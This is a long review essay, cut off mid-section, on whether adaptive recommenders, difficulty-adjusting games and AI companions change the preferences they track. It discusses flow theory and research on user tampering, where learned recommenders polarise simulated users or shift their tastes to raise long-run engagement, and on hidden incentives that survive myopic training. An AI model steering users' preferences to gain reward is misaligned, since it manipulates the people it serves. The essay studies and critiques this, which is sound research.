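# Do adaptive recommenders and AI companions change the preferences they track?

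## What adaptive systems do, and what counts as changing a preference

An adaptive system is software that records how a person responds to it and uses that record to choose what to offer next. The most familiar kind is the recommender, which selects or ranks items such as videos, posts, songs or products. Some video games become harder or easier as the player succeeds or fails, and some tutoring programs pick the next exercise based on a pupil's earlier answers. A more recent kind is the companion, a conversational AI system that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support, whether or not its developers intended that use.

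Developers design these systems to track a person's tastes or abilities. But what people watch, play and talk to also affects their tastes and abilities, so a system that tracks them may change them as well. The size of the change could depend on the system's objective, which is the quantity its developers build or train it to maximise. Many commercial systems maximise some form of engagement, meaning measured use such as clicks, time spent, messages sent or return visits. Developers design other systems to raise test scores or reported satisfaction, and the difficulty controls in some games mainly to keep the player alive a few minutes longer.

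### The feedback loop

Every adaptive system makes an offer, records the person's response, revises its estimate of the person, and uses that estimate to choose the next offer. Engineers call this a feedback loop because the offers affect the behaviour that the system uses to choose later offers.

A video app might show a new user a row of twelve clips, and she opens one about bread and watches it to the end. The app records both actions and raises its predicted probability that she will open other baking clips, so the next day's row holds three of them instead of one. If she opens two of the three, the estimate rises again. By then the app has a revealed preference, meaning one that it inferred from her behaviour and that she has never stated.

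*Colwell's Castle Defence* (Colwell and Glavin, 2018) describes a game in which the player defends a castle gate against waves of enemies. The first wave has 10, and in the ordinary version each later wave adds three. The adaptive version takes the health that the player's character and the gate have left at the end of a level, halves the gate's figure, and averages the two. The result places the player in one of five tiers, which determines how many enemies the next wave adds. A character at 60 and a gate at 80 give (60 + 40) / 2 = 50, which falls in the fourth tier and adds four enemies. A score of 21 or less would have added only one. Colwell and Glavin also tried changing the enemies' speed and damage, but early testers noticed.

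An AI companion offers its user messages. For example, a man might write that his manager humiliated him in a meeting, the companion replies with sympathy and a question, and he answers at length. The companion's language model uses the conversation so far as input for its next reply. If the product has a memory feature, it may also store a note about the manager and start the next day's chat with it. There can also be a slower feedback loop, in which the company trains later versions on users' ratings or on how long conversations last, and the responses of many thousands of people change what each of them receives.

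Some responses reveal more than others. The health a player has left after a battle is a fairly direct measure of how well they played. A click may come from interest, irritation or a misleading thumbnail, and a long message to a companion may mean the person feels understood or has nobody else awake to talk to.

### A changed preference and its look-alikes

A person's preference is what she would choose, or rate highly, from a fixed menu with fixed information. Her choice depends on the menu M, her information I and her tastes θ, and her preference has changed only if θ has. To detect such a change, an observer has to hold M and I fixed, but an adaptive system varies the menu with every offer, and many of the offers give her information.

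Tastes also change for reasons unrelated to software, as people grow older, move house and make new friends. The relevant measure is therefore the induced preference shift, a change in preference that would not have happened without the system. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) argue in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that designers should estimate such shifts before they deploy a recommender. This is difficult because at least five other things can produce the same pattern in a log of clicks.

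New information is the hardest of these to classify. Freitas-Groff (2021), in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, gives the example of a recommender showing someone a YouTube channel she has never come across. She may then watch every new video on it, which makes her behaviour easier to predict. Yet she may have wanted this sort of channel all along without knowing that it existed. Freitas-Groff also posted the question to a forum as zdgroff (2021), where Ozzie Gooen replied that the line between information and preference looks thin. He asked whether people who disagree about abortion differ in their information or their preferences. The definition above does not resolve that problem, but a researcher can use it to investigate by giving both groups the same facts and seeing how much of the difference remains.

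A better estimate of an old taste can also look like a new taste. Suppose someone who has loved opera for thirty years joins a music service, which starts her on pop because most people like pop. Over a month the service offers more opera and she plays more of it. Her listening log looks as if her taste moved from pop to opera, but only the service's estimate changed. A research post from Facebook (2021) draws a related distinction, between a recommender that gives too much weight to interactions that don't reflect users' real preferences and users whose preferences have drifted towards the recommended items. Colwell and Glavin found a clear case of misjudged skill while testing their castle game. Weak players kept landing in the middle tier because the gate was still in good condition in the early rounds, even when the player's character had taken heavy damage. After they halved the gate's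 weight, the same players, with no change in skill, started in the second tier and later dropped to the first.

Boredom with repetition is a real but temporary change in the person. A listener who skips a song on the fortieth hearing may enjoy it again a few months later. Someone who opens a feed out of habit at every bus stop is responding to a cue, and might well choose a book if asked to pick between the two. People's ratings can also differ from their behaviour, which is why psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the urge to have it again.

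Finally, a change in what an app offers can look like a change in preference. If an app stops showing documentaries, its users stop watching them there, including those who would still pick one first. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017) describes the statistical form of this problem. A user's preferences affect what she clicks today, and through her past clicks they also affect what the platform shows her today. A platform that models her behaviour without accounting for its own recommendations will confuse the two influences and treat her choice from the few items it showed her as a choice from everything available.

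### Russell's claim and an objection

The best-known statement that recommenders change preferences is in the computer scientist Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*. Russell writes that typical content-selection algorithms maximise click-through, the probability that a user clicks on what she sees. Users whose choices are easier to predict click more, so he argues that the way to maximise clicks is to make users more predictable, rather than just show them what they already like. He adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable in this sense, and he lists among the consequences a resurgence of fascism and possibly the end of the European Union and NATO.

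The argument needs several things to be true together. People's preferences must be malleable by what they see, a shift must make later clicks more likely, and training must be able to pick up that later gain and reward the offers that led to it. The last condition depends on the system's horizon, which is how far ahead it counts the results of its actions. A myopic system, one that counts only the next response, gets no credit for a user who becomes more predictable next month. (Carroll and colleagues, Russell among them, later tied the incentive to systems that developers train over a long horizon.)

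Freitas-Groff accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated system would do what Russell describes, but doubts that the systems of 2021 were doing it. He argues that making people more predictable is hard, so noise would swamp any gain from trying, as would the much larger gain from showing people what they are already likely to click. In the forum thread, he wrote that an algorithm would have to recommend many videos over a long time to shift someone's outlook, and that the clicks on those videos would surely matter more to its reward than any change in behaviour that followed.

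The point about noise looks weaker for a large platform, because an effect that nobody could detect in one user can be visible in the average over a hundred million. The point about existing tastes is stronger. It implies that most of what a recommender does is serve existing tastes, but not that those tastes stay the same, because the item a user is most likely to click today may also change what she likes.

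A commenter in the thread, reallyeli, offered more or less this as the simpler explanation. People click on extreme political content, so a system that maximises clicks supplies it, and a steady supply makes some of them more extreme. The system doesn't have to gain from that change for it to happen. The outcome for the user may be identical under either explanation, but the remedies differ. If Russell is right, shortening the system's horizon removes the pressure to change users. On the simpler account, a short-sighted system does the same damage, so the developer has to change what the system maximises.

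Neither side of that discussion had much evidence. Another commenter, Flodorner, pointed out that Facebook had experimented with deep reinforcement learning, a training method that can account for delayed rewards, to decide which notifications to send. This made him more worried, though he noted that a myopic method, which considers only immediate rewards, might have worked just as well for Facebook. The experiment shows that at least one large platform had tried a method that can account for delayed rewards, but not whether anyone's preferences changed.

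### Flow, and games that adjust themselves

Adaptive games usually track what players can do, and only indirectly what they like. Designers took their account of how ability relates to enjoyment from the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi, who called absorbed, enjoyable concentration "flow". In *Flow*, he attributes this state to activities that have rules requiring people to learn skills, set goals, give feedback and make control possible. These activities also stand apart from ordinary life, as a match or a ritual does. His later *Finding Flow* adds that the challenge should be just about manageable and should fully use the person's skills.

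Csikszentmihalyi's diagram puts skill on one axis and challenge on the other, with flow in a diagonal channel between them. People feel anxious above the channel, where the challenge exceeds their skill, and bored below it, where their skill exceeds the challenge. His example is a boy called Alex who is learning tennis. At first Alex can barely get the ball over the net, and doing so is fun. As he improves, hitting the ball back and forth becomes dull, or he meets a better player, sees how much harder the game can be, and feels anxious about how badly he plays. If he is bored, he can give up tennis or return to flow by finding a harder challenge, such as a slightly better opponent. If he is anxious, he has to become more skilful. In theory he could lower the challenge instead, but Csikszentmihalyi thinks this is difficult in practice, since people find it hard to ignore a challenge once they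 know of it.

Either way, Alex ends up further along the channel, with more skill and a harder game, but practice will make that game dull too. This is why Csikszentmihalyi holds that flow leads to growth. People stop enjoying an activity at a fixed level, so they stretch their skills to get the enjoyment back. He cites a Canadian ethnographer's account of the Shushwap of British Columbia, whose elders reportedly moved the whole village every 25 to 30 years, when life had become too predictable.

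Alex's preferences have changed by any reasonable standard. Given a choice between an hour of patting the ball over the net and a close match, Alex would have chosen the patting as a beginner and would choose the match now. This happened without an adaptive system, so an adaptive game whose players come to want harder levels may have done no more than let them practise. Anyone who credits the software with the change has to show what the same hours on a non-adaptive game would have done. Csikszentmihalyi also warns against reading his diagram mechanically, because people respond to the challenge they perceive and the skill they think they have, and two people in the same objective situation may feel quite differently about it.

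In *AI for Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment in Games*, Hunicke and Chapman set out to engineer a system that keeps players in the channel. Dynamic difficulty adjustment automatically changes a game's difficulty in response to how the player is doing, and their system, Hamlet, did this in the shooting game Half-Life. *Exploring Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment in Videogames* (Sepulveda, Besoain and Barriga, 2020) dates this work to 2004.

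Hamlet detects what Hunicke and Chapman call flailing, in which a player repeatedly drifts towards a state where her supplies cannot meet the immediate need. The calculation comes from inventory theory, the mathematics of stock and demand. If the damage in each time step has mean μ and variance σ², then the total damage after t steps roughly follows a bell curve with mean μt and variance σ²t. The risk of a shortfall is the probability that this total exceeds the player's current health. In an invented example, a player with 45 points of health who loses an average of 3 points a second, with a variance of 16, has about a 12 per cent chance of running out by ten seconds and about an 80 per cent chance by twenty. The method assumes that each hit is independent of the one before, which is probably unrealistic in a gunfight.

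When the forecast is bad, Hamlet can adjust enemies that are already attacking, for instance by making them less accurate. It can also change what the player has yet to meet, by weakening later enemies or leaving more health packs on the bodies of beaten ones. Hunicke and Chapman favour seamless changes, and Sepulveda and colleagues also hold that a good system adjusts without the player noticing. Csikszentmihalyi thought it hardly practicable to return to flow by lowering the challenge, since Alex cannot easily pretend that he never saw the better player. But a game can lower the challenge without telling the player, so an anxious player can get back into the flow channel without becoming more skilful. Flow theory does not settle whether this keeps her playing long enough to improve or removes her reason to improve.

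Hunicke and Chapman also describe two policies that could run on the same measurements. The "comfort zone" keeps players at around half their health, with dips towards 25 per cent and peaks towards 75. The "discomfort zone", for experienced players, keeps them fighting back from 15 or 20 per cent health most of the time. A player with the same record would get a different game under each policy because the policies have different goals. The paper reports no results from players. Hunicke and Chapman planned to fit people with heart-rate monitors and count the work a success if the adjusted game kept them equally aroused and alive for longer.

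The game designer Jenova Chen thought that players should adjust a game's difficulty themselves. *Design Flow in Games*, part of his thesis, lists problems with leaving this to software. The software can detect only button presses, not flow, and performance is a poor substitute. Someone happily jumping about in Super Mario without finishing a level would seem to be failing, as would someone who keeps dying in Grand Theft Auto because the stunts are funny. The rules for adjusting difficulty also reflect the designer's own preferences. And automatic adjustment focuses on matching challenge to skill but neglects the sense of control, which is also part of flow. *Flow in Games*, Chen's 2007 article, lists eight components of flow, including concentration, clear goals and an altered sense of time, and says that an activity need not have them all.

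Chen's first prototype, a reaction game called Traffic Light, asked players between rounds whether they wanted to go faster or slower. *Implement Flow in Games* reports that this lengthened play from one or two minutes to between five and twelve, but that the constant questions broke players' concentration. So in his next game, flOw, Chen built the choice into the play. The player steers a creature through 20 levels and moves to a harder or easier one by choosing what it eats. People downloaded flOw more than 350,000 times in two weeks, and Chen reports that the word fans used most was "addicting".

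Chen had set out to compare games with and without his method, but his evidence was downloads and fan comments, which don't provide that comparison. Smeddinck later tested an adapted version of flOw and found that the type of adjustment affected how much autonomy players felt they had, while automating the adjustment made no notable difference to their overall experience. In his 2007 article, Chen treats the duration of flow as the main criterion of quality, but an observer would find it hard to tell from time spent playing, which is engagement. Some companies have since set difficulty to directly maximise how much people play.

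### Four tests for the evidence

A study that claims an induced preference shift should have a comparison group, ideally a randomly assigned one. Without one, researchers can't separate the system's effect from the effects of growing up, practice like Alex's, or that month's news. Comparing heavy users with light users doesn't solve this problem, because people who already want something look for more of it.

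The two groups should then choose from the same menu with the same information. This rules out the changed menu and the improved estimate as explanations, since the researcher sets the options and the system's guesses play no part. In the forum thread, zdgroff sketched a similar experiment in which one group is exposed to a recommender and another is kept away from it, then both are put in the same environment to see whether the first has become more predictable. He conceded that his design did not control for information. Briefing both groups on the options before they choose could partly address this.

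A third test is whether the difference persists after the system is gone. Boredom and an evening's mood fade with rest, so a choice made five minutes after a session is weak evidence of a lasting change. Habits can also outlast the system, so persistence cannot rule them out. A deliberate choice made away from the phone and the usual cue is better evidence that the difference is more than habit.

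Finally, a study needs to compare the system with a version that does not adapt, or that adapts towards another objective. A trial that compares using an app with not using it measures the effect of the whole product, and videos can change people's tastes whatever order they are shown in, as television did. Only a comparison with a non-adaptive ordering, such as random or most-popular, isolates the effect of adaptation, and only changing the objective while holding everything else equal shows whether the objective matters. Hamlet's comfort and discomfort policies would have made a good experiment of this kind. To separate Russell's explanation from the simpler one, reallyeli suggested a stricter test, in which the algorithm chooses between an item that many people will click and an item that fewer will click but that leaves those who click it more polarised.

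The castle game shows how easily the last comparison can go wrong. Thirty people played both versions without knowing which was which, and Colwell and Glavin concluded from questionnaires that the adaptive one was more enjoyable. But everyone played the fixed version first, so any effect of the adjustment can't be separated from the effect of practice. Colwell and Glavin reply that practice could exaggerate the apparent effect only for weak players, since the adjustment should make strong players reach lower levels, and it did. But they chose the eight weakest and eight strongest players for analysis partly by their results in the experiment. If those results include the first round of games, luck would have put some players in each group, and both groups' results would tend to move towards the average in the second round even without the adjustment.

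## Models of a system that changes what it measures

In a mathematical model, the researcher decides how people respond to what they see. The comparison that went wrong in the castle game is easy to run in such a model, because the same simulated person can try two different systems, starting the second with the same tastes and no practice from the first. But the result depends on the response the researcher chose. Researchers have used these models to work out whether a system that only serves existing tastes would change them anyway, and whether a system that plans ahead would gain by changing them.

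### Drift without planning

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, represent a person's taste as a list of numbers p, one for each attribute that an item can have. An item has a similar list, q. Multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results gives p·q, the person's affinity for the item, which is positive if she likes it and negative if she doesn't. After she has seen the item, her taste becomes

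p + η(p·q)q,

rescaled so that its length is still 1. The rate η sets how far one item moves her. An item she likes pulls her taste towards it and an item she dislikes pushes it away, in both cases in proportion to how strongly she feels.

Suppose a viewer's taste is (0.8, 0.6), with comedy first and drama second, and the service shows her a pure comedy, (1, 0). Her affinity for it is 0.8. At a rate of 0.5, the comedy entry grows by 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, giving (1.2, 0.6), which rescales to about (0.89, 0.45). Each comedy divides the ratio of drama to comedy by 1.5, so after five of them her taste is roughly (0.995, 0.1). Her starting point makes little difference. Even a viewer whose affinity for comedy is only 0.1 would reach 0.985 after ten showings.

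Dean and Morgenstern point out that maximising ratings is almost trivial under this rule. The service finds any item the user likes a little and keeps recommending it, and its total shortfall from perfect ratings stays below a fixed limit however long it runs. It doesn't have to forecast anything, much as in reallyeli's explanation of why people's politics become more extreme.

The drift in this model doesn't depend on personalisation either. Dean and Morgenstern took their rule from a 2019 paper on mass media by Hązła and colleagues, in which everybody sees the same content and the population splits into two opposed camps even when that content is random. With personal recommendations, each user instead drifts towards whichever item the service keeps choosing for her. If there are fewer items than users, people who began with different tastes converge on the same item, which Dean and Morgenstern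 call mode collapse.

Always showing a user the item closest to her taste still pulls her taste towards that item, unless the two match exactly. Dean and Morgenstern propose choosing items at random instead, with probabilities set so that the pulls cancel on average. If her taste lies midway between two items, 30 degrees from each, the service shows each with equal probability. Her taste then stays near its starting point, provided that each new item moves it less than the one before. To do this, the service needs her original taste, or an estimate of it, and a catalogue with suitable items on both sides of it.

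In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) model a user's interest in each item as a number that can rise or fall without limit. They call the feedback loop degenerate if that number moves arbitrarily far from its starting value, and they prove that this happens under mild conditions when the system shows an item again and again. Roughly, the conditions are that interest above some threshold always has some chance of rising further, and interest below it always has some chance of falling further.

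They also ran a simulation with 100 items, in which the recommender showed five at a time for 5,000 rounds. The simulated user was more likely to click on items that interested her, and each click or refusal changed her interest slightly. One recommender chose items at random, one knew her interests exactly, two learned them from her clicks, and the last ranked items by how quickly clicking would raise her interest. Under every recommender except the random one, both the items shown and her strongest interests soon narrowed to five. The random recommender also shifted her interests, but much more slowly and in both directions. Her interests changed fastest under the recommender that ranked items by how quickly her interest would grow. In this simulation, that recommender also collects the most clicks in the long run, so choosing a recommender by its clicks over a long enough period would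 favor it.

The best remedies Jiang and colleagues found were to keep recommending some items at random and to keep adding new ones, so that no item comes up too often. But adding a small amount of noise to the recommender that was given the user's interests sped up the drift, because the noise led it to items whose appeal grew faster.

A simpler version of their model shows how much the result depends on assumptions about the user. Suppose a user's interest after each showing is (1 + k) times its previous value plus a constant. Her interest moves toward an extreme without limit when k is above zero, but settles at a fixed level when k is between −2 and 0. If her interest falls back as an item becomes familiar, k is in the lower range and no recommender can drive her to an extreme. The model doesn't show which kind of user is more common.

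A recommender that estimates tastes accurately may still have changed them. In *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025) analyse a recommender that assumes tastes are fixed, although its recommendations draw users' tastes towards the recommended items. Under certain conditions, it still ends up with a correct estimate of what users prefer, even though their preferences have changed since the start. In this model, the more the system exploits what it has learned instead of trying other items, the more it can polarise its users.

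### When planning ahead makes influence pay

Russell goes further than drift and claims that a system can gain from changing its users. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives this idea a general form. It starts from the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard description of a system that acts in steps. An MDP consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function R that scores each step. The system looks for a policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward over a horizon of H steps. Because R never changes, an MDP cannot represent a person who comes to judge the same thing differently.

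A Dynamic Reward MDP adds a set Θ of what Carroll and colleagues call cognitive states. A cognitive state θ includes everything that affects how the person evaluates what happens, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ. The transition function gives the probability of the next θ along with the next state, so an action can change how the person evaluates later ones. The full model is ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩.

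In Carroll and colleagues' main example, Bob is in either a natural or an influenced state. At each step the system can show him conspiracy theories, which puts him in the influenced state, or do nothing, which returns him to the natural one. In his natural state Bob rates being shown this material at −100, but once influenced he rates it at +100. If the system shows it to him at every step, the first rating is −100 and the rest are +100, so the total over H steps is 100(H − 2). This is negative for one step, zero for two and positive for three or more. Carroll and colleagues conclude that at any horizon above two, the best policy is to influence Bob every time.

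The answer depends on scoring each step by the views Bob holds at that step. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained for long-term engagement are scored in much the same way, since a click records what the user wants when she clicks. A system that used Bob's original views throughout would not influence him, but if he had been a conspiracy theorist when it first measured him, it would keep him one. Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives and find drawbacks in all of them. The answer also depends on the numbers. If Bob's first rating were −1,000, influencing him would raise the total score only at horizons above 11.

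Carroll and colleagues also prove a result for a simple case with two reward functions, in which a person who has changed can't change back. If the system's long-run average reward is higher after the change than it could be without it, then changing the person always yields more total reward over a long enough horizon. The loss from changing someone occurs only once, so a steady gain of any size eventually exceeds it. In an invented example, a service that gives up 20 clicks to change a user and then gains 0.05 clicks a day recovers the loss after 400 days.

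"Long enough" may therefore be longer than many people keep an account. The theorem does not resolve Freitas-Groff's doubt about the systems of 2021. It establishes that influence eventually benefits a recommender, but gives no reason to think that the benefit comes within the period any real recommender takes into account.

### Why a shorter horizon helps only in part

Shortening the system's horizon is the obvious remedy, and it works for Bob because a myopic system predicts a rating of −100 and does nothing. It also rules out any influence that takes more steps than the horizon covers.

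But some kinds of influence benefit the system immediately. Clickbait gets a click today and reduces the user's trust later, so a system with a one-step horizon chooses it every time, whereas a system with a longer horizon has an incentive to avoid it. Carroll and colleagues report that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer horizons. Lengthening the horizon for this reason may create incentives for slower kinds of influence, and Carroll and colleagues conclude that changing the horizon isn't guaranteed to remove every incentive. Dean and Morgenstern's viewer drifts towards comedy even though the service has no horizon beyond the next film.

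It can also be hard to tell how long a system's horizon is. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) asked what would make myopic learning systems behave as if they took the future into account. Auto-induced distributional shift is their term for a change that a system causes in its own incoming data. For example, a news recommender judged by how well it predicts clicks can improve by making better predictions or by ending up with users who are easier to predict. They call an incentive to cause such a shift hidden if training never leads the system to act on it, and revealed if training does.

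Krueger and colleagues built a very small test, based on the prisoner's dilemma, in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more in the current round than cooperating, but having cooperated in the previous round adds one point. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 a round, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The agent was set to count only the current round, so it should defect, and with ordinary training it nearly always did.

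They then added population-based training, which trains many copies of an agent at once and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Large populations now often learned to cooperate, even though each agent still considered only its reward from the current round. An agent that happened to be cooperating benefited from its own earlier moves, so it scored well at selection and was copied. Cooperation emerged even when selection followed every round, perhaps because an agent that is cooperating now was probably also cooperating in the previous round.

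By the same reasoning, a company that runs several versions of a recommender for a month and keeps the one with the highest engagement is selecting for engagement over the whole month. This is true even if its engineers correctly describe each version as myopic because it counts only the next click.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service in which showing an article always raises the reader's interest in its topic, and readers use the service more or less depending on how much the top article interests them. Population-based training improved the recommender's predictions faster, but readers' interests and the mix of readers also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, the service typically had only one type of reader left. Among equally accurate recommenders, population-based training produced extra change only when accuracy was above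 60 per cent, which suggests that a weak recommender can't exploit the incentive.

The loss of readers can also look like a change in preferences. If moderate readers leave and extreme ones stay, the average reader becomes more extreme even though nobody has changed their mind. Krueger and colleagues measured the loss of readers separately from changes in readers' interests, and a study of a real platform would need to do the same.

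The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that any later benefit from its actions goes to another learner. In the small tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly its original level, except in some small populations with very frequent selection, where agents still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time. It did not work well in the news simulation.

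### User tampering

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) considers recommenders that developers deliberately train for long-term engagement. The paper calls it user tampering when such a system influences a user's opinions through its suggestions as part of a policy that maximises her engagement over time.

Their argument begins with a diagram of causes. In the simplest version, a user's recent clicks and the next recommendation determine what she clicks next, and her clicks determine the reward. In their example, two students have clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because politics interests her and Bob (not the Bob above) because his friends appear in the photographs. The system has identical records for both, but Alice is more likely to open an article on federal politics. The diagram therefore needs a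 hidden variable for the interests that clicks don't capture.

Adding this variable creates another route to reward, because a recommendation can change the user's interests, which affect her later clicks. Training on long-run clicks favours any recommendation that changes her interests in ways that lead to more clicks, even though the system has no record of the interests themselves. Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that developers can't easily remove this route by redesigning what the system records. They also find that existing remedies for reward tampering (a system interfering with its own reward signal) don't solve the problem.

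They then applied Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the total future reward of each action, to recommending political content to simulated users. The algorithm consistently learned to polarise users with its early recommendations, after which content that matched their new views succeeded more reliably. Sparr (2022), in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, explains that the result relies on people becoming more polarised after seeing opposing views, an effect that Bail and colleagues had reported from social media in 2018. The researchers built this effect into the simulation but didn't instruct the algorithm to use it. Sparr built another simulation that deliberately rewards manipulation, and cautions that it isn't meant to prove that such tampering is happening or that the systems of the time were capable of it.

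### Estimating a shift before release

Carroll and colleagues (2022) propose estimating a new recommender's effect on preferences by using records that a platform could keep anyway of the items it showed and the one the user chose. They train a neural network to predict each next choice in two stages. The network first estimates the user's current preferences, and a fixed formula then converts those preferences and the items on offer into a probability for each item. To predict well, the network has to learn how preferences change in response to earlier items. The developer can then use it to simulate how preferences would change under a recommender that no user has tried, feeding each simulated choice back in as if a user had made it.

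Carroll and colleagues also need a baseline to compare the forecast with. Ideally, they would use the preferences of someone who could see and process all the available content without a recommender. No such person exists, so they use the preferences that a user would develop under a recommender that picks items at random, and call the resulting changes natural preference shifts.

The distance between the two paths is a sum over time:

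D = Σₜ E[xₜ·uₜ − xₜ·uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ].

Here xₜ is the item the user chooses at step t, uₜ is her preference under the new recommender, and uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ is her preference on the path the developer trusts. E is the average over chance. The formula measures how much more she likes what she consumes than she would have liked it on the trusted path. In the earlier example, the viewer's taste has moved to (0.89, 0.45), but under random recommendations it would have stayed at (0.8, 0.6). If she chooses a comedy, that step adds 0.09.

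The measure misses any change in taste that doesn't affect the items she chose. If she had chosen only comedies, the distance would be zero even if her taste had moved from (0.8, 0.6) to (0.8, −0.6), so that she now disliked drama as much as she had once liked it.

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users because they needed to know the users' true preferences. They adapted an economic theory in which people gradually take on convenient preferences, weighing the enjoyment they expect from future offers against loyalty to their present tastes. Tastes were points on a circle, and users began near 130 degrees. To bring out the incentive Russell describes, they made users' choices more predictable in certain regions, most of all around 270 degrees, so that a recommender could raise engagement by shifting their tastes there. The network learned from 7,500 simulated histories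 of ten steps each. It estimated preferences almost as well as a method that knew the true rules.

They then compared recommenders by the sum of three scores. Each score is the engagement value of the items users chose, but one uses the users' current preferences, one their initial preferences, and one their natural preferences. They trained the penalised recommender on all three scores, weighted equally, and the others only on the score for current preferences.

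| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon recommender got the most engagement by shifting users' preferences far from where they started and into one region. On average, users would have slightly disliked what they ended up consuming if their preferences had not changed. The myopic recommender shifted preferences in the same direction, but less far. On the combined score, the long-horizon recommender did 35 per cent worse than the myopic one, which did 40 per cent worse than the penalised one.

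The 40 per cent figure deserves little weight, because the penalised recommender was trained on the same sum later used to rank it. The comparison between the two unpenalised recommenders is more informative, since neither was trained on the other two scores. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement from the penalty as slight, but 5.28 is about 30 per cent below 7.49, which a company might not consider slight. It is only 8 per cent below the myopic recommender's 5.71. A penalised myopic recommender even gained engagement, scoring 6.20 against 5.71 without the penalty, though Carroll and colleagues call its behaviour somewhat arbitrary.

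These scores were calculated from the true rules of the simulation, which no platform would have. Scores from the learned network were 8.91 instead of 6.33 for the unpenalised long-horizon recommender and 14.87 instead of 16.05 for the penalised one. The ranking was still correct, but the score was too high for the recommender that shifted users most. A company that used the network to decide whether a shift was small enough to accept would have been too permissive.

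The baseline is also less neutral than the word "natural" suggests. In the simulation by Jiang and colleagues, random recommendations shifted interests too. A random feed also reflects the catalogue, so if a service stocks mostly celebrity news, the natural path is how preferences change when people see mostly celebrity news. The baseline is therefore a reasonable test of what adaptation adds, but a poor guide to how preferences would change without the service. Carroll and colleagues present it as an approximation and acknowledge that a penalty for leaving the trusted path will also discourage some harmless changes.

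### How much depends on the assumed user

The models differ in how seeing an item changes a person's preferences. An article on a topic a reader dislikes raises her interest in that topic under Krueger and colleagues' rule but lowers it under Dean and Morgenstern's. In Carroll and colleagues' 2022 simulation, users adapt to what they expect the service to offer. Dean and Morgenstern mention evidence that people quickly tire of very similar recommendations, which would counteract the drift in preferences, but their rule does not include boredom.

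Many different rules produce a shift, which makes the possibility more credible, but this is weaker support than it seems because the researchers chose rules under which a shift could occur. Krueger and colleagues say they built the change into their news simulation, and Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting in which a long-horizon recommender would act on its incentive. The models can still refute general claims, such as that a recommender which only serves existing tastes must leave them unchanged, or that a myopic one is always safe, because one counterexample is enough.

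The models show much less about the size of the change. Dean and Morgenstern prove that repeating a liked item moves taste towards it at any constant positive rate, but whether anyone would notice depends on the rate. The change that took one comedy at a rate of 0.5 takes about 406 comedies at a rate of 0.001. Someone who watches two films a week would need almost four years, during which age, friends and boredom could easily have a larger effect.

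Estimating such a rate for real people is difficult. A platform records people's choices but not the preferences behind them, so a developer can check whether a fitted model predicts clicks but not whether it has the preferences right. Carroll and colleagues found that using a wrong formula for how people choose made predictions of their choices worse, so poor predictions are one warning sign for developers. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the model must also be fitted to records from several different ones. The newest model described here, by Lankireddy and colleagues, is still theoretical, and its description of how users change comes from research on opinion dynamics. On learning preference change from data, their paper cites Carroll and colleagues, who tested their method on simulated users, and a 2023 paper by Wang and colleagues that deals mainly with shifts caused by factors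 outside the recommender.

An experiment could avoid some of this difficulty by testing the assumed response directly. Researchers could repeatedly show people an item they mildly like, then ask them to rate it. The rating should rise if Dean and Morgenstern's rule holds and fall if people get bored. To detect an incentive to change preferences, researchers would have to compare recommenders that differ only in how far ahead they plan, because one that doesn't plan ahead can move people in the same direction as one that does.

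## Field experiments with adaptive difficulty in games

Online games allow comparisons that are hard to make elsewhere outside a simulation, because the developer controls everything the player meets, can randomly assign thousands of players to different versions, and records every move. Some researchers have used such experiments to test an idea that game designers took from flow theory, that people enjoy a game most when its challenge matches their skill. Game companies have used them to test systems that adjust difficulty to keep people playing.

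### Does matching challenge to skill produce enjoyment?

Pooled results from 28 studies show a moderate correlation between flow and a balance of challenge and skill. This balance correlates less strongly with intrinsic motivation, the wish to do something for its own sake. Both correlations are weaker in work and education. Clear goals and a sense of control also correlate with flow.

Some researchers define flow as the state in which challenge and skill match, which makes the claim that flow depends on this balance almost impossible to disprove. Engeser and Rheinberg (2008) avoided this problem in *Flow, performance and moderators of challenge-skill balance* by measuring the components of the experience instead. Their three studies only partly supported the claim, and the relationship between balance and flow varied with how important people thought the activity was.

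An experiment can vary the challenge directly. The theory predicts that people will play longest at some middle difficulty and leave sooner when the game is easier or harder, a pattern known as an inverted U. In *Optimizing Challenge in an Educational Game Using Large-Scale Design Experiments*, Lomas, Patel and colleagues (2013) tested this prediction in Battleship Numberline, a browser game popular in schools. In one version, the player reads that a submarine is hiding at a number, such as 20, and clicks where that number falls on a line from 0 to 100. The wider the submarine, the less accurate the click has to be.

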